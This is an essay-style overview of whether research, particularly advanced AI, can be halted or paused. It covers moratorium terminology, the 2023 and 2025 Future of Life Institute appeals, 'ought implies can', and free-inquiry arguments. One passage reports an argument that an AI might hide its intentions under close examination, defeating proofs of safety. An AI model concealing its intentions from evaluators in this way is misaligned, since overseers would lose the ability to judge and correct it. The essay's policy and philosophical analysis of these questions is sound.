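# Can the Development of a Scientific or Technological Capability Be Halted, and What Does It Mean to Pause It?

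## What it means to pause, halt or slow a capability

Scientists, companies and governments have sometimes agreed, or tried to agree, not to do something they could already do or were close to being able to do. The best-known agreements cover nuclear tests, genetic engineering and human cloning. Since 2023, the most disputed candidate for such an agreement has been advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

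Doubters of these efforts claim that nobody can stop research, that nobody should, and that governments can restrict only how people use the results. These claims need different evidence. History and engineering bear on whether people can stop research, but whether they should is a moral question.

Human embryo editing shows that whether research can be stopped, whether it should be stopped, and whether its use is easier to restrict are separate questions. In March 2019 Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis, Emmanuelle Charpentier and others called in the journal *Nature* for a worldwide moratorium on using germline editing, which changes heritable DNA in sperm, eggs or embryos, to make children. According to The Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing*, the proposal covered the implantation of edited embryos and the creation of children from edited sperm or eggs, but not laboratory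 research. A supporter of the moratorium might believe that governments could close the laboratories but shouldn't, or that they should but couldn't. Someone who thinks clinics are as hard to police as laboratories can agree that nobody can stop the research, but deny that its use is any easier to restrict.

In practice, people conflate these claims. Greg Benson, a computer scientist quoted in ITPro's *What would pausing AI development actually achieve?*, called a pause on AI "virtually impossible" because individuals could already build and run their own language models (AI systems trained on text). Benson suggested instead restricting the industries and applications that use them. But if individuals can run models unobserved, that is also a reason to doubt that use of the models can be restricted.

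### Capabilities and the work behind them

A capability is something people have the knowledge, tools and skills to do, whether or not they do it. The United States and Russia could still test a nuclear weapon in the open air, though neither has done so since a 1963 treaty banned such tests.

People do curiosity-driven research to find something out, with no particular use in view. It is close to what the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the handbook governments use to count research spending, calls basic research. Development turns knowledge into a working artefact or method. Deployment puts it to use outside the place where it was developed.

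A halt has to apply somewhere between basic research and deployment, but it can be hard to choose where. The OECD points out that people who do basic research may not know what applications will follow, so a rule against research with a dangerous purpose will miss work that has no practical purpose yet. The stages also don't come in a fixed order, since development can feed basic research, and basic research can lead straight to a product. A halt on deployment alone leaves the finished technology in the laboratory. *We're Not Ready* (2023), an essay on AI policy, cites rules against deploying large language models but not against training them as an example of regulation aimed at the wrong thing.

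Halting an activity is also different from withdrawing knowledge. Once a result is public, anyone can copy it, and no later decision can make its readers forget it. An activity lasts only as long as people keep doing it, and they need wages, equipment, materials and permission, any of which someone can withhold. The saying that nobody can put the genie back in the bottle is therefore true of a published method, but it doesn't show that the next experiment can't be stopped. Knowledge can itself be lost. The OECD warns that results held only in researchers' minds are at risk, and by the same reasoning a long halt could erode practical skill even where the papers survive.

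### Kinds of stop

A halt is a stop to a defined activity, with or without an end date. A pause is a halt meant to end on a set date or when a stated condition holds. A moratorium is a publicly declared pause, voluntary or legally binding, that covers a group of actors. Lander and colleagues used "moratorium" this way. In the text reprinted by UNAM Global, they proposed a fixed period with no clinical germline editing, after which nations would keep withholding approval until certain conditions held, and said they did "not mean a permanent ban".

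*Deconfusing Pauses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes a moratorium from slowing. It describes a moratorium as a long-term settlement among the great powers, backed by the threat of force if necessary, whereas one country can slow development alone through safety rules or liability law. The post argues for dropping the word "pause" because it blurs this distinction.

Pacing limits the speed of development without stopping it. Team Human's petition *Keep Humans in Control of AI* calls for pacing in the form of "a global slowdown through international agreements". Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has also backed pacing while opposing a general pause.

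Relinquishment means giving up a line of development with no intention of resuming it. The computer scientist Bill Joy used the word in a 2000 essay on the dangers of new technologies. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), used the term "restraint" for a decision to refrain indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it.

The word "decision" matters because Maas also collected delays that nobody chose. The flying shuttle appeared only in 1733, after five thousand years of weaving, apparently because no one had seen the opportunity earlier. People in England did not pursue mechanised sawmills for centuries because many wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The shuttle's delay is not evidence about whether people can halt a technology on purpose. The sawmill case is odder, because the belief in a ban seems to have had the same effect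 as a real one.

A temporary pause can also become indefinite. Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) distinguishes past moratoriums that ended quickly, such as the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research and the 2014 US funding pause on certain virus research, from those that turned into indefinite bans. The 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests became a treaty in 1963. Germany's moratorium on nuclear energy after the 2011 Fukushima accident was supposed to last three months but became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant in the country.

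### Six questions that fix what a pause means

In September 2023, people who all thought AI was dangerous held an online debate about pausing it. They could not agree on what "pause" meant, as the blogger Scott Alexander reported in *Pause For Thought* (2023). One participant, David Manheim, complained in *What's in a Pause?* (2023) that agreeing or disagreeing with a policy means very little if the policy has no details. A proposal for a pause can supply those details by answering six questions.

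1. Which activity stops? *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) covers plans that aim variously at making AI chips, at the computing power that goes into a model, and at research on better algorithms. In September 2026 CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urged limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Lawmakers often have something much smaller in mind. Among the forty legal instruments in *The Law of Stop* (2026) are a European rule requiring a stop button on certain AI systems and a Californian one giving a provider 96 hours to revoke the licence of a customer who has disabled the labelling of AI-made content. Neither provision stops anyone from developing anything.
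2. Which actors stop? A single leading company could pause by itself and spend its lead over its rivals. Manheim objected that a lone announcement is not credible without assurances and favours the least responsible developers.
3. For how long? If a rival is two years behind, Alexander reasoned, the longest pause that keeps the lead is a shade under two years. The trouble is that nobody may know the size of the lead.
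4. What triggers it? A pause can begin at once, on a date or after an event. Some debaters wanted to wait until just before dangerous AI arrives, because safety researchers learn more from advanced models than from primitive ones. They would have to recognise the moment. Manheim preferred laws, passed in advance, that from 2025 would ban training or deploying any system larger than OpenAI's GPT-4 unless an international body had reviewed it.
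5. What ends it? The answer may be a date, a condition or the decision of some authority, and a condition needs somebody to judge whether it holds. Manheim imagined safety experts relaxing the rules one type of system at a time.
6. What work continues meanwhile? Manheim would have kept existing systems in service and allowed academic research on them, along with safety research that did not itself require building dangerous systems.

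### Two proposals compared

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014, organised two appeals that differ greatly in what they would stop and for how long. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of 22 March 2023 with more than 30,000 signatures, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which has more than 134,000 signatures, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the work.

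| Question | Open letter, March 2023 | Statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Which activity? | Training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Developing superintelligence |
| Which actors? | All AI laboratories; in practice, the few able to train such systems | No actor named, so presumably everyone |
| For how long? | At least six months | No stated length |
| What triggers it? | Nothing further: it starts at once, and governments step in if the laboratories do not act quickly | No stated trigger |
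| What ends it? | The passing of time | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support |
| What continues? | Other AI research, the use of existing systems, and work on safety rules | Not stated; the organisers favour controllable AI tools |

Both texts are vague about the activity to be paused. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggests defining "more powerful than GPT-4" by a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to create a model. The signatories wanted the pause to be verifiable but, as Fortune (2023) noted, did not explain how to verify it.

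Superintelligence is even harder to define. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release for the institute, defined it as AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks". The paragraph of context above the Statement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, has "essentially all cognitive tasks" instead. A system could meet the looser definition well before the stricter one.

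In the 2023 open letter, the signatories asked for a pause of at least six months. That minimum period ended on 22 September 2023, but they had added that powerful systems should be developed only once developers are confident of their effects. Some thought six months was far too short. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone, declined to sign and wrote in TIME that the signatories were asking for too little.

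The 2025 prohibition has no fixed end date, but it counts as a pause because it would end once there was scientific consensus and public support. Those conditions may never be met. Barnett had argued two years earlier that a demand for proof of safety could go unmet for decades or even centuries, because an AI might hide its intentions under close examination. Consensus is easier to reach than proof, but the signatories did not specify how much agreement among scientists would be enough, how to measure public support, or who would decide. If either condition is never met, the prohibition amounts to relinquishment, whatever its supporters intended. However, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who signed, described it in Hardin's press release as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

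The ending condition also drew the sharpest objection. Dean Ball, a critic of the Statement, said he would have kept quiet about a flat "never". In the exchange that Mowshowitz recorded, Ball objected to "until proven safe" because he could not see how existing research would proceed in practice. He had a point, because if showing that superintelligence is safe requires experiments close to what is forbidden, the prohibition could block the research needed to lift it. The physicist Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of a statement of values, but whoever drafts the law would still have to answer the six questions.

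Much of the opposition to a moratorium concerns feasibility more than desirability. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) write that most critics think a moratorium is infeasible because each state gains by defecting. Two of them work with the institute, and they also cite its poll, in which 64% of Americans thought that superintelligence should wait until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

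### Three measures of success

A pause can succeed by stopping the activity, by delaying the capability, or by giving people time that they use for its intended purpose. A pause that succeeds in one of these ways may still fail in another.

The easiest thing to check is whether the activity stopped. The 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause failed that test. When the six months ran out, Future of Life Institute director Anthony Aguirre said in the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that AI companies were still "recklessly rushing" to build more powerful systems.

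Delay is harder to establish, because it requires a comparison with a world in which nobody paused. Even if every laboratory had complied with the pause proposed in 2023, there might have been no delay. Most participants in the debate that Alexander described expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next large training run anyway. Chips would also have kept improving during the pause, so developers could have caught up in one jump afterwards, an effect known as compute overhang. The reverse happened with the sawmills, which were delayed for a long time without being halted.

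The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules, and governments to use it to set up regulators, audits and liability law. The Future of Life Institute conceded within days that the governments' part would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". By September it could point to a stronger draft of the European AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House, while the psychologist Gary Marcus, another signatory, complained that no new laws had passed. The letter may have helped to bring about some of these developments, but they did not use time gained by a pause, because no pause took place.

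*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) expresses this last measure mathematically. A developer promises to keep the hazard of its work below a ceiling $\bar{c}$ and to finish by a deadline. If it pauses at time $t$, the hazard after a further time $v$ is $w(t)e^{-m(t)v}$, where $w(t)$ is the hazard when the pause begins and $m(t)$ is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The hazard is therefore highest at the start of the pause, and a developer that pauses when $w(t)$ is above the ceiling has already broken its promise. The pause must also last long enough to keep the hazard under the ceiling after development resumes, and it must fit within the lead, which is the time the developer can give up without missing the deadline. In one worked case, even an immediate pause would need 35.5 months of safety research, but the lead is only 12 months. A developer that stopped for the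 full year would have halted the activity and delayed the capability, but would still resume work at a level of risk it had promised to avoid.

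## Does a duty to stop presuppose that we can stop?

Many people who oppose halting a line of research never get as far as asking whether a halt would be good. They think it can't happen, and for them that settles what anyone ought to do. Others make both objections, as Dario Amodei does in calling a pause on AI infeasible and undesirable. Taken alone, the argument from inevitability has three steps, with X standing for the work in dispute:

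1. Nobody can stop X.
2. An agent ought to do something only if the agent can do it.
3. Therefore nobody ought to stop X.

Philosophers call the principle in step 2 "ought implies can". Kant and G. E. Moore accepted it, and most philosophers still do. If both premises are true, and "can" means the same thing in each, the conclusion follows. But it doesn't show that X is worth doing or that anyone ought to help with it. The claim that nobody can stop X is also hard to judge, because the people who make it rarely explain whom they mean by "nobody" or what they think would prevent them from stopping it.

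### Whose ability?

One laboratory can't stop a whole field, so by the principle that "ought" implies "can", it has no duty to do so. But it can stop its own work, because it employs its own staff and runs its own machines, and the principle doesn't affect any duty it may have to do that.

For this reason, the philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith insists on naming the agent in *Understanding Political Feasibility*. In her example of emigration from North Korea, Kim Jong-un could easily lift the restrictions on leaving, but Australia can hardly take in North Koreans while those restrictions remain, so it isn't useful to ask whether emigration is feasible without specifying for whom.

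A laboratory may reply that stopping would be pointless because a rival would do the same work a few months later. That may be true, and may even be a good reason to carry on, but it concerns the consequences of stopping, not the laboratory's ability to stop. The argument needs evidence about how soon rivals would do the work and whether they would be more careless. It also won't persuade anyone who thinks that taking part in dangerous work is wrong whatever others do.

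### Groups with no way to decide

When people talk about a halt, "we" usually means a larger group, such as the industry, the scientific community or humanity. Lawford-Smith holds that what such a group can do depends on whether its members have a procedure for making decisions together. If the grapes in a vineyard are about to go bad, it is feasible to pick them when a fruit-pickers' union is free to do the job, but not when the only people nearby are one willing picker and a crowd of unwilling ones, even though there are enough hands. A company has a board and a state has a government, but the world's AI developers have nothing comparable. In that sense, there may be no agent that can stop the field.

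It would be odd if this excused everyone. In *Precis of Utopophobia*, the political philosopher David Estlund (2020) imagines two doctors, Slice and Patch, whose patient will die without surgery. If Slice cuts and nobody stitches the wound, the patient will die in agony. Each doctor will go golfing whatever the other does. Slice shouldn't cut, since no one will stitch, and Patch has no wound to stitch. Neither seems to be breaking a duty, yet many people feel that the two have wronged the patient.

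Estlund answers with what he calls a plural requirement. It ought to be the case that Slice cuts and Patch stitches, and each must do their part if the other does. The requirement applies to the two acts together and doesn't bind either doctor separately.

Two rival laboratories fit this pattern if each will continue whatever the other does and a lone pause would make things worse. In that case neither has a duty to stop, even though it ought to be the case that both stop. If a lone pause would do some good, the analogy fails, and each laboratory may have an ordinary duty of its own to stop. The requirement that both stop is hard to act on because it binds no agent. Estlund accepts this because he thinks understanding justice is valuable even where it has no practical use.

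A laboratory with no duty to stop alone may still have a duty to propose talks, or to announce that it will stop if its rivals do. The doctors, for example, could have phoned each other. Lawford-Smith points out that individuals can sometimes form a group that can make decisions, though only if at least one other person is willing.

### What "cannot" means

Someone who says a halt can't happen may mean that it is physically impossible, that institutions block it, that it would cost too much, or that the people concerned don't want it. Only some of these obstacles could cancel a duty to stop.

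If ought implies can, no one has a duty to do what is physically impossible. No government can recall a published method, so on this principle none has a duty to. Lawford-Smith calls such limits hard constraints. Some are permanent, like the laws of nature, while others hold only for a time or for one agent, like the absolute limit of a budget.

Institutional obstacles are mostly what she calls soft constraints, which make success less likely without ruling it out. A regulator may have no legal power to close a laboratory today, but a legislature can grant that power next year.

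An action can require a great sacrifice and still be possible. Lawford-Smith imagines a man, Brett, who could stage his wife's favourite opera in a desperate attempt to save their marriage, but only by using all his time and money. This would be extremely hard, but he can do it, and whether he should is a separate question. A company that says it can't afford to pause is usually in the same position. It could pause, but it thinks the sacrifice is too great. That may be a fair defence, but it is a moral one, and the company has to argue for it.

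The remaining obstacle is unwillingness. Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, gives the best-known argument that people's unwillingness to do something doesn't show that they can't do it. People often fail to do things they could easily do. In his later summary, he adds that he will never dance like a chicken during a lecture, though he easily could.

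A harder case is the person who can't bring himself to act. Estlund's example is Bill, who dumps his rubbish by the roadside because he is too selfish to make himself take it to the kerb. Bill has no phobia or compulsion, and Estlund says it would be silly for him to claim that his selfishness releases him from the duty. The excuse would fail even if the whole human race were like Bill, because if it fails for him, it fails for each other person who offers it.

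Estlund's argument defines ability this way: a person can do something if she would tend to succeed were she to try and not give up. Bill passes that test. In *Justice and Feasibility* (2017), Pablo Gilabert objects that Bill seems to be someone who won't act, or who finds it hard, rather than someone who can't will it. Phobias and similar conditions are the real candidates for an inability to will, and Estlund sets those aside. Gilabert also doubts that anyone can intentionally do what they can't will to do. Nicholas Southwood likewise thinks the argument fails, but in a way that leaves Estlund another route to his conclusion. Estlund's *Reply to Wiens* (2015) defends the view that being unable to bring oneself to act is not the same as being unable to act.

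Who is right makes little difference to a debate about halting research. A board that keeps going because it doesn't want to lose market share is unwilling to stop, rather than unable to as someone with a phobia might be, and Gilabert agrees that this kind of unwillingness doesn't remove a duty.

Unwillingness to comply still affects what anyone should propose. Estlund discusses an economy, devised by the political theorist Joseph Carens, in which people work to maximise their pre-tax income even though the state will then share it out equally. If people wouldn't work on those terms, society ought not to set the system up, though it may still be true that society ought to both set it up and work as it requires. Similarly, governments may have a duty to agree on a halt and keep to it, even if a treaty would be a bad idea because they would all break it.

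### Feasibility by degrees

Most claims that a halt "can't happen" are really claims that it probably won't work. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, separate two tests that suit these different claims. A categorical test rules an outcome in or out, while a comparative test ranks outcomes by how feasible they are. In her own paper Lawford-Smith gives both a simple form. An outcome $O$ passes the categorical test if some agent has an available action $A$ with

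$$P(O \mid A) > 0,$$

that is, if the action would give the outcome any chance at all. Its degree of feasibility is $P(O \mid A^{*})$, where $A^{*}$ is the action that gives it the best chance.

The probability is conditional on the agent choosing the action. Lawford-Smith leaves out the agent's own reluctance, because otherwise people could shrink their obligations by being stubborn. Other people's reluctance does count, as part of the circumstances in which the agent acts. Suppose a government's best plan would give a worldwide halt a 15% chance. The government can't lower that figure by pointing to its own lack of enthusiasm, but the figure already reflects the hostility of rival governments. For a small country with little influence, the figure might be close to zero.

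With a 15% chance of success, the government can't use "ought implies can" as an excuse. It has to ask whether that chance justifies the harm the attempt would do, and whether something less ambitious would do better. Gilabert describes strikers choosing between demanding a 20% raise, which will probably fail, and demanding 10%, which will probably succeed. They should take the safer option if they are in severe need, but the gamble is easier to justify if they are comfortable. Campaigners face a similar choice between a full halt and mere pacing.

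Low odds don't remove a duty to try, either. Estlund notes that nobody has the ability to draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck, even though it might happen. Gilabert replies with a case in which a psychopath will kill your son unless you draw that card. You should still draw a card, even though your chance of success is only one in 52.

He also thinks agents can have what he calls dynamic duties, which are duties to expand what they will be able to do later. Lawford-Smith can't speak Portuguese, but she can enrol in a class. Governments that can't yet check whether others are keeping an agreement can pay for research on verification, and a regulator without powers can ask for them. So even if we can't stop X today, we may have a duty to work towards being able to stop it.

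This idea needs limits, because almost anything would be feasible if we only had to imagine a chain of steps leading to it. Lawford-Smith doesn't want to call ending world poverty feasible merely because it would happen if every country took steps available to it. Someone has to be able to take the next step, and the more the outcome depends on other people's choices, the weaker the claim that it is feasible for that person.

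### Should a laboratory promise a pause it would break?

So far, an agent's own unwillingness has been no excuse. But an agent that knows it will fail later still faces an awkward choice now. Philosophers discuss this problem using the example of Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Smith (then Holly Goldman) introduced in 1978 and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter took up in 1986. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a student asks the professor to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and writes the review, the student gets a first-rate job offer. If the professor declines, someone else gives mediocre comments and the student gets a second-rate offer. If the professor agrees but doesn't write the review, the student gets no offer. The professor is able to write the review but wouldn't do it after agreeing.

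Possibilists think the professor ought to agree, because agreeing and then writing the review is the best course of action open to the professor. Actualists think the professor ought to decline, because agreeing would actually lead to a worse outcome. Both sides accept that the professor can write the review, but they disagree about whether the professor should treat future failings as fixed when deciding what to do today.

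A laboratory invited to join a pause faces the same choice. Suppose that joining and keeping the pause has a value of 10, joining and secretly breaking it has a value of −5, and declining but proceeding carefully has a value of 3. The laboratory can keep the pause, but if it joined, it would cheat.

| View | Should it join? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Possibilism | Yes, and keep the pause | Joining belongs to the best course it can complete, worth 10 |
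| Simple actualism | No | Joining would lead to −5, declining to 3 |
| Jackson and Pargetter's actualism | It ought to join and keep the pause, but it ought not to join | Among whole courses the best is 10; among first steps, declining beats joining by 3 to −5 |
| Securitism | It depends on what a decision today could secure | If a sincere decision now would hold, 10 is within reach; if not, the best it can secure is 3 |

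Jackson and Pargetter avoid the apparent contradiction in their answer by denying that a duty to do two things together implies a duty to do each of them. The blog post *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes their distinction between evaluating options and choosing which set of options to compare. A different set can give a different "ought". The laboratory can also avoid breaking any duty. If it joined and kept its word, it would no longer be true that joining leads to cheating, so it would no longer have a duty to decline.

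On securitism, a view Douglas Portmore has developed, whether the directors should join the pause depends on why the company would cheat. If they are already planning to cheat when they sign, they ought to join and intend to comply, because they could drop the plan. They should decline if a later management would break the pause whatever today's directors resolve.

Both main views have troubling implications. A laboratory that follows the possibilist's advice and joins will end up at −5, which is 8 worse than if it had declined. Possibilists reply that the laboratory also has a conditional duty to decline, given that it is going to cheat. Actualists seem to reward bad character, since the laboratory escapes a duty to join by being dishonest. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, actualism implies that a murderer who would otherwise kill ten people tomorrow ought to kill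 one today.

Suppose the laboratory could also invite inspectors. This would reduce the total by 2, but the laboratory would keep the pause under inspection, for a total of 8. An actualist would tell it to invite them, since 8 is more than 3. A strict possibilist wouldn't require it to, because the laboratory could keep the pause without inspectors and get the full 10. This is close to an objection that Timmerman and Swenson have raised against possibilism, that it can excuse people from doing anything about their own bad tendencies. The actualist gives better practical advice here, because a laboratory that expects to break its word has good reason to accept inspectors, even if it could keep the pause without them.

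The example also assumes that everyone knows the laboratory would cheat. In practice they would have to guess. If $p$ is the chance that it keeps the pause, joining has the higher expected value when

$$10p - 5(1-p) > 3,$$

which means when $p$ is above 8/15, or about 53%. A later paper, *Probabilism*, claims to resolve the conflict between the two camps by treating the future as open.

None of this justifies a government in assuming that a laboratory will behave well just because it could. The dispute is about an agent's own future conduct, and other people's conduct is outside the agent's control on either view. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, gives the example of a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right. Similarly, a possibilist official who expected the laboratory to cheat could advise it not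 to join, while believing that it ought to.

Declining doesn't free the laboratory from blame, however. Estlund observes that the professor has a duty to decline only because accepting would lead to failure. Likewise, the laboratory is compensating for its own untrustworthiness. Gilabert, who is torn over a similar case of a party leader liable to become corrupt, thinks that someone who takes the safer course should regret it and try to become more reliable.

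### Is the principle true?

If "ought" does not imply "can", the argument from inevitability fails even where a halt is impossible. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has argued since 1984 that "ought" only suggests "can" in conversation. People don't usually tell others to do the impossible, so a listener assumes that the act is possible, but in his view the duty can exist even when it isn't.

Vladimir Chituc and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, tested how ordinary people judge obligations to do the impossible in *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions* (2016). Participants read about Adams, who has promised to meet Brown for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. In one story his car breaks down. In the other he decides he would rather not go and stays at home until 11:45. In both stories he can no longer arrive on time. Participants then judged whether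 it was still true at 11:45 that he ought to meet Brown at noon.

*An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'* (Henne, Chituc and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which participants judged whether a man named Adams ought to keep an appointment he could no longer make. When he had stayed at home on purpose, 60% said yes. When his car had broken down, 68% said no. In a second experiment, these judgements correlated with how much participants blamed the agent, not with whether they thought he was able to act. In separate experiments by Wesley Buckwalter and John Turri, 80% of participants said that a man was obliged to pick up a friend at the airport even though he physically couldn't.

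The results didn't change when Chituc and colleagues excluded everyone who thought the agent could still act, which weakens the objection that participants misread the stories. Henne and colleagues answer another defence of the principle, that philosophers use "ought" in a special sense, by saying that philosophers would then have to explain that sense and why anyone else should care about it. However, Miklos Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Paulo Sousa reported experiments in 2017 that favoured the principle.

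The more damaging reply, which Henne and colleagues partly concede, is that their stories concern a third person looking back at a promise, and "ought" might still imply "can" when people ask what they themselves should do now. People deciding about a halt are asking that question, and telling them to do something they know is impossible doesn't help them. So the experiments refute, at most, the claim that "ought" implies "can" simply because of what the words mean. They weaken the argument from inevitability less than the paper's title suggests.

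Chituc's experiments bear most directly on agents who have made themselves unable to stop. A laboratory might sign contracts it can't cancel and then claim that it has no choice. Most of the participants would presumably reject that excuse. Someone who accepts that "ought" implies "can" could reject it too, because the laboratory had a choice when it signed and may have had a duty not to give up its ability to stop.

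### The reverse inference and the belief in inevitability

Some enthusiasts for technology reason in the opposite direction, arguing that people ought to build a technology because they can. This is one form of what critics call the technological imperative. The principle that "ought implies can" doesn't support this argument, because it only makes ability a condition of duty. People can do many pointless or wicked things, and being able to test nuclear weapons in the open air, for example, is no reason to test them. To conclude that people ought to build a technology, an enthusiast needs a further claim about the good it would do.

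A second form of the imperative is a prediction that whatever people can build, somebody will. Estlund's distinction between "won't" and "can't" applies here too, since being able to do something doesn't mean that anyone will. People often infer from the prediction that the more careful developers should build the technology first. That advice depends on whether those developers would be more careful and on how their rivals would respond, which is the subject of payoff models of racing.

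In her December 2022 essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts questioned the prediction. She argued that people who feared advanced AI had hardly considered slowing it down, and that many dismissed the idea as hopeless without looking into it. Yet the same people were willing to work on the technical problem of making such systems safe, however hard it looked.

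The belief that a halt is impossible can go untested for a long time. If everyone holds it, nobody tries to organise a halt, and the absence of halts then looks like evidence. Matthijs Maas, writing in Verfassungsblog, describes a bias in the historical record that has a similar effect. People remember new weapons and failed treaties but pay little attention to technologies that nobody built. When a state did hold back, people later tend to assume that the technology would never have worked.

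The belief that development is inevitable can also help make itself true. On Lawford-Smith's account, the feasibility of an outcome depends partly on other people's motivation. A laboratory that expects its rivals to continue has less reason to stop, and if it continues, it confirms their expectation that it would. An attempted halt is therefore less likely to succeed when more developers believe that development is inevitable.

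This works only up to a point. Confidence won't give inspectors a way to detect secret work if they don't have one, and a developer that believes everyone else will stop may see a chance to get ahead. A belief can also be correct even if no one has tested it. Maas himself thinks restraint would be harder for AI than for many of the technologies that states abandoned, because several of those needed years of work with an uncertain payoff and produced nothing to sell along the way.

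## Moral arguments for and against halting research

A government that can halt a line of research still needs a moral reason to do so, and defenders of free research deny that any reason is good enough. During the 1970s dispute over recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, *Who Decides Who Decides?* described the idea that outsiders must not arbitrarily constrain inquiry as a basic belief of educated people in the West. The various arguments for that belief don't all protect the same kinds of work.

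### Knowledge as a good in itself

The simplest argument against halting research is that knowledge is good in itself and a halt keeps people from gaining it. This doesn't rule out every halt, because the drawbacks of pursuing something good in itself can outweigh its value. To reach that conclusion, a defender has to add that freedom of inquiry outranks all other values.

In *The Recombinant DNA Debate*, the philosopher Stich (1978) argued that free inquiry is a right with limits, using two examples of studies that nobody would permit. A researcher studying the married life of professors can't watch a professor's bedroom without his consent, and a researcher studying the effects of plutonium on small children can't give it to them. Stich also noted that it was mostly opponents of recombinant DNA research who brought up the claim that the right is unlimited, apparently so that they could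 refute it.

Stich found a weaker version more plausible. Under it, a government would let research continue even if a ban would do slightly more good, and would ban it only when the advantage of doing so became very large. He didn't say how large that advantage would have to be.

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, doubted that freedom of thought covers experiments. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) argued that modern technology changes the basis of ethics, and in 1976 he applied this idea to research. As de Oliveira and de Souza (2021) explain in *A ciência pode tudo?*, he granted that the pursuit of truth should be free, since one person's knowing a truth harms nobody and leaves no less of it for others. But he thought this reasoning covered only contemplation, because an experiment is an action and people are responsible for what their actions do to others.

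Jonas thought that experimenters once imitated nature on a small scale, but that some modern experiments have effects nobody can undo. His most worrying example was recombinant DNA. A biologist has to create the new organism before studying it, because no simulation will do, and the organism can then reproduce and spread without help.

Jonas gives a good reason to judge experiments by the same standards as other actions, but this doesn't show that any particular experiment is wrong, and most laboratory work endangers no one. Some opponents of recombinant DNA research argued that it was wrong because it might possibly produce a plague. Stich replied that a rule against everything that might possibly end in catastrophe would also forbid chemistry and plant breeding. Giving up the research might end in catastrophe too, if a changing climate one day threatened to cause a famine that only quickly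 altered crops could prevent.

He took more seriously a rule that work must stop unless people know with considerable assurance that disaster is very unlikely, though this rule ignores the benefits. The rule can also be easier to satisfy than it looks. For a recombinant bacterium to cause an epidemic, it would have to be harmful, escape, survive outdoors and outcompete wild microbes. Scientists can measure how likely some of these steps are. If the chance of escape is one in 1,000, and the chance that an escaped strain survives is also one in 1,000, the chance of an epidemic from that strain can't exceed one in a million, however likely the other two steps are.

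### Correcting mistakes

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the classic argument that free inquiry corrects error. Everyone can be mistaken, including authorities who want to silence an opinion, and people discover their mistakes by hearing opinions they reject. Mill concludes that authorities should not silence even false opinions, because arguing against them reminds people of the reasons for believing what is true.

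This is a serious objection to some research halts. If the danger is imaginary, the forbidden experiments may be the only way to find that out, in which case the halt prevents people from correcting the mistake. But Mill was writing about opinions, and he accepted that actions can't be as free. In his example, a newspaper may print that corn dealers starve the poor, but the state may punish someone who says so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. By the same reasoning, a biologist's freedom to argue in print that a virus could become more infectious does not automatically include the right to make a more infectious virus.

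The philosopher Philip Kitcher attacked the other premise, that inquiry brings people closer to the truth. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), he considered research into whether a disadvantaged group has less natural ability than others. If the public is prejudiced, it will overrate evidence against the group and discount evidence in its favour, so even careful studies can strengthen a false belief. A finding against the group would also harm it far more than a finding in its favour would help it. Kitcher concluded that scientists in such a society should not do this research.

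Kitcher opposed a legal ban on such research, partly because a ban would convince people that the government was hiding the truth. His argument also depends on facts about public prejudice that somebody has to establish, and a government that wanted to suppress an embarrassing study could always claim that the public would misread it. Mill's warning about fallible authorities applies here. Kitcher's argument is better suited to advising scientists on which projects to choose than to justifying a government's power to ban research.

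### Science without a director

In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist and philosopher Polanyi (1962) compared scientists to people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another. Each watches what the others fit and tries the next piece that this makes possible. He argued that no central authority knows enough to choose all those steps, so one that tried to direct science would bring it virtually to a standstill.

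Polanyi had seen a mild attempt to direct research come to nothing. In 1945 the body that distributed public money to British universities asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects. Polanyi sat on the chemistry committee, which recommended a strong school of analytical chemistry. He was a professor of chemistry at Manchester, and nobody there ever mentioned the recommendation to him.

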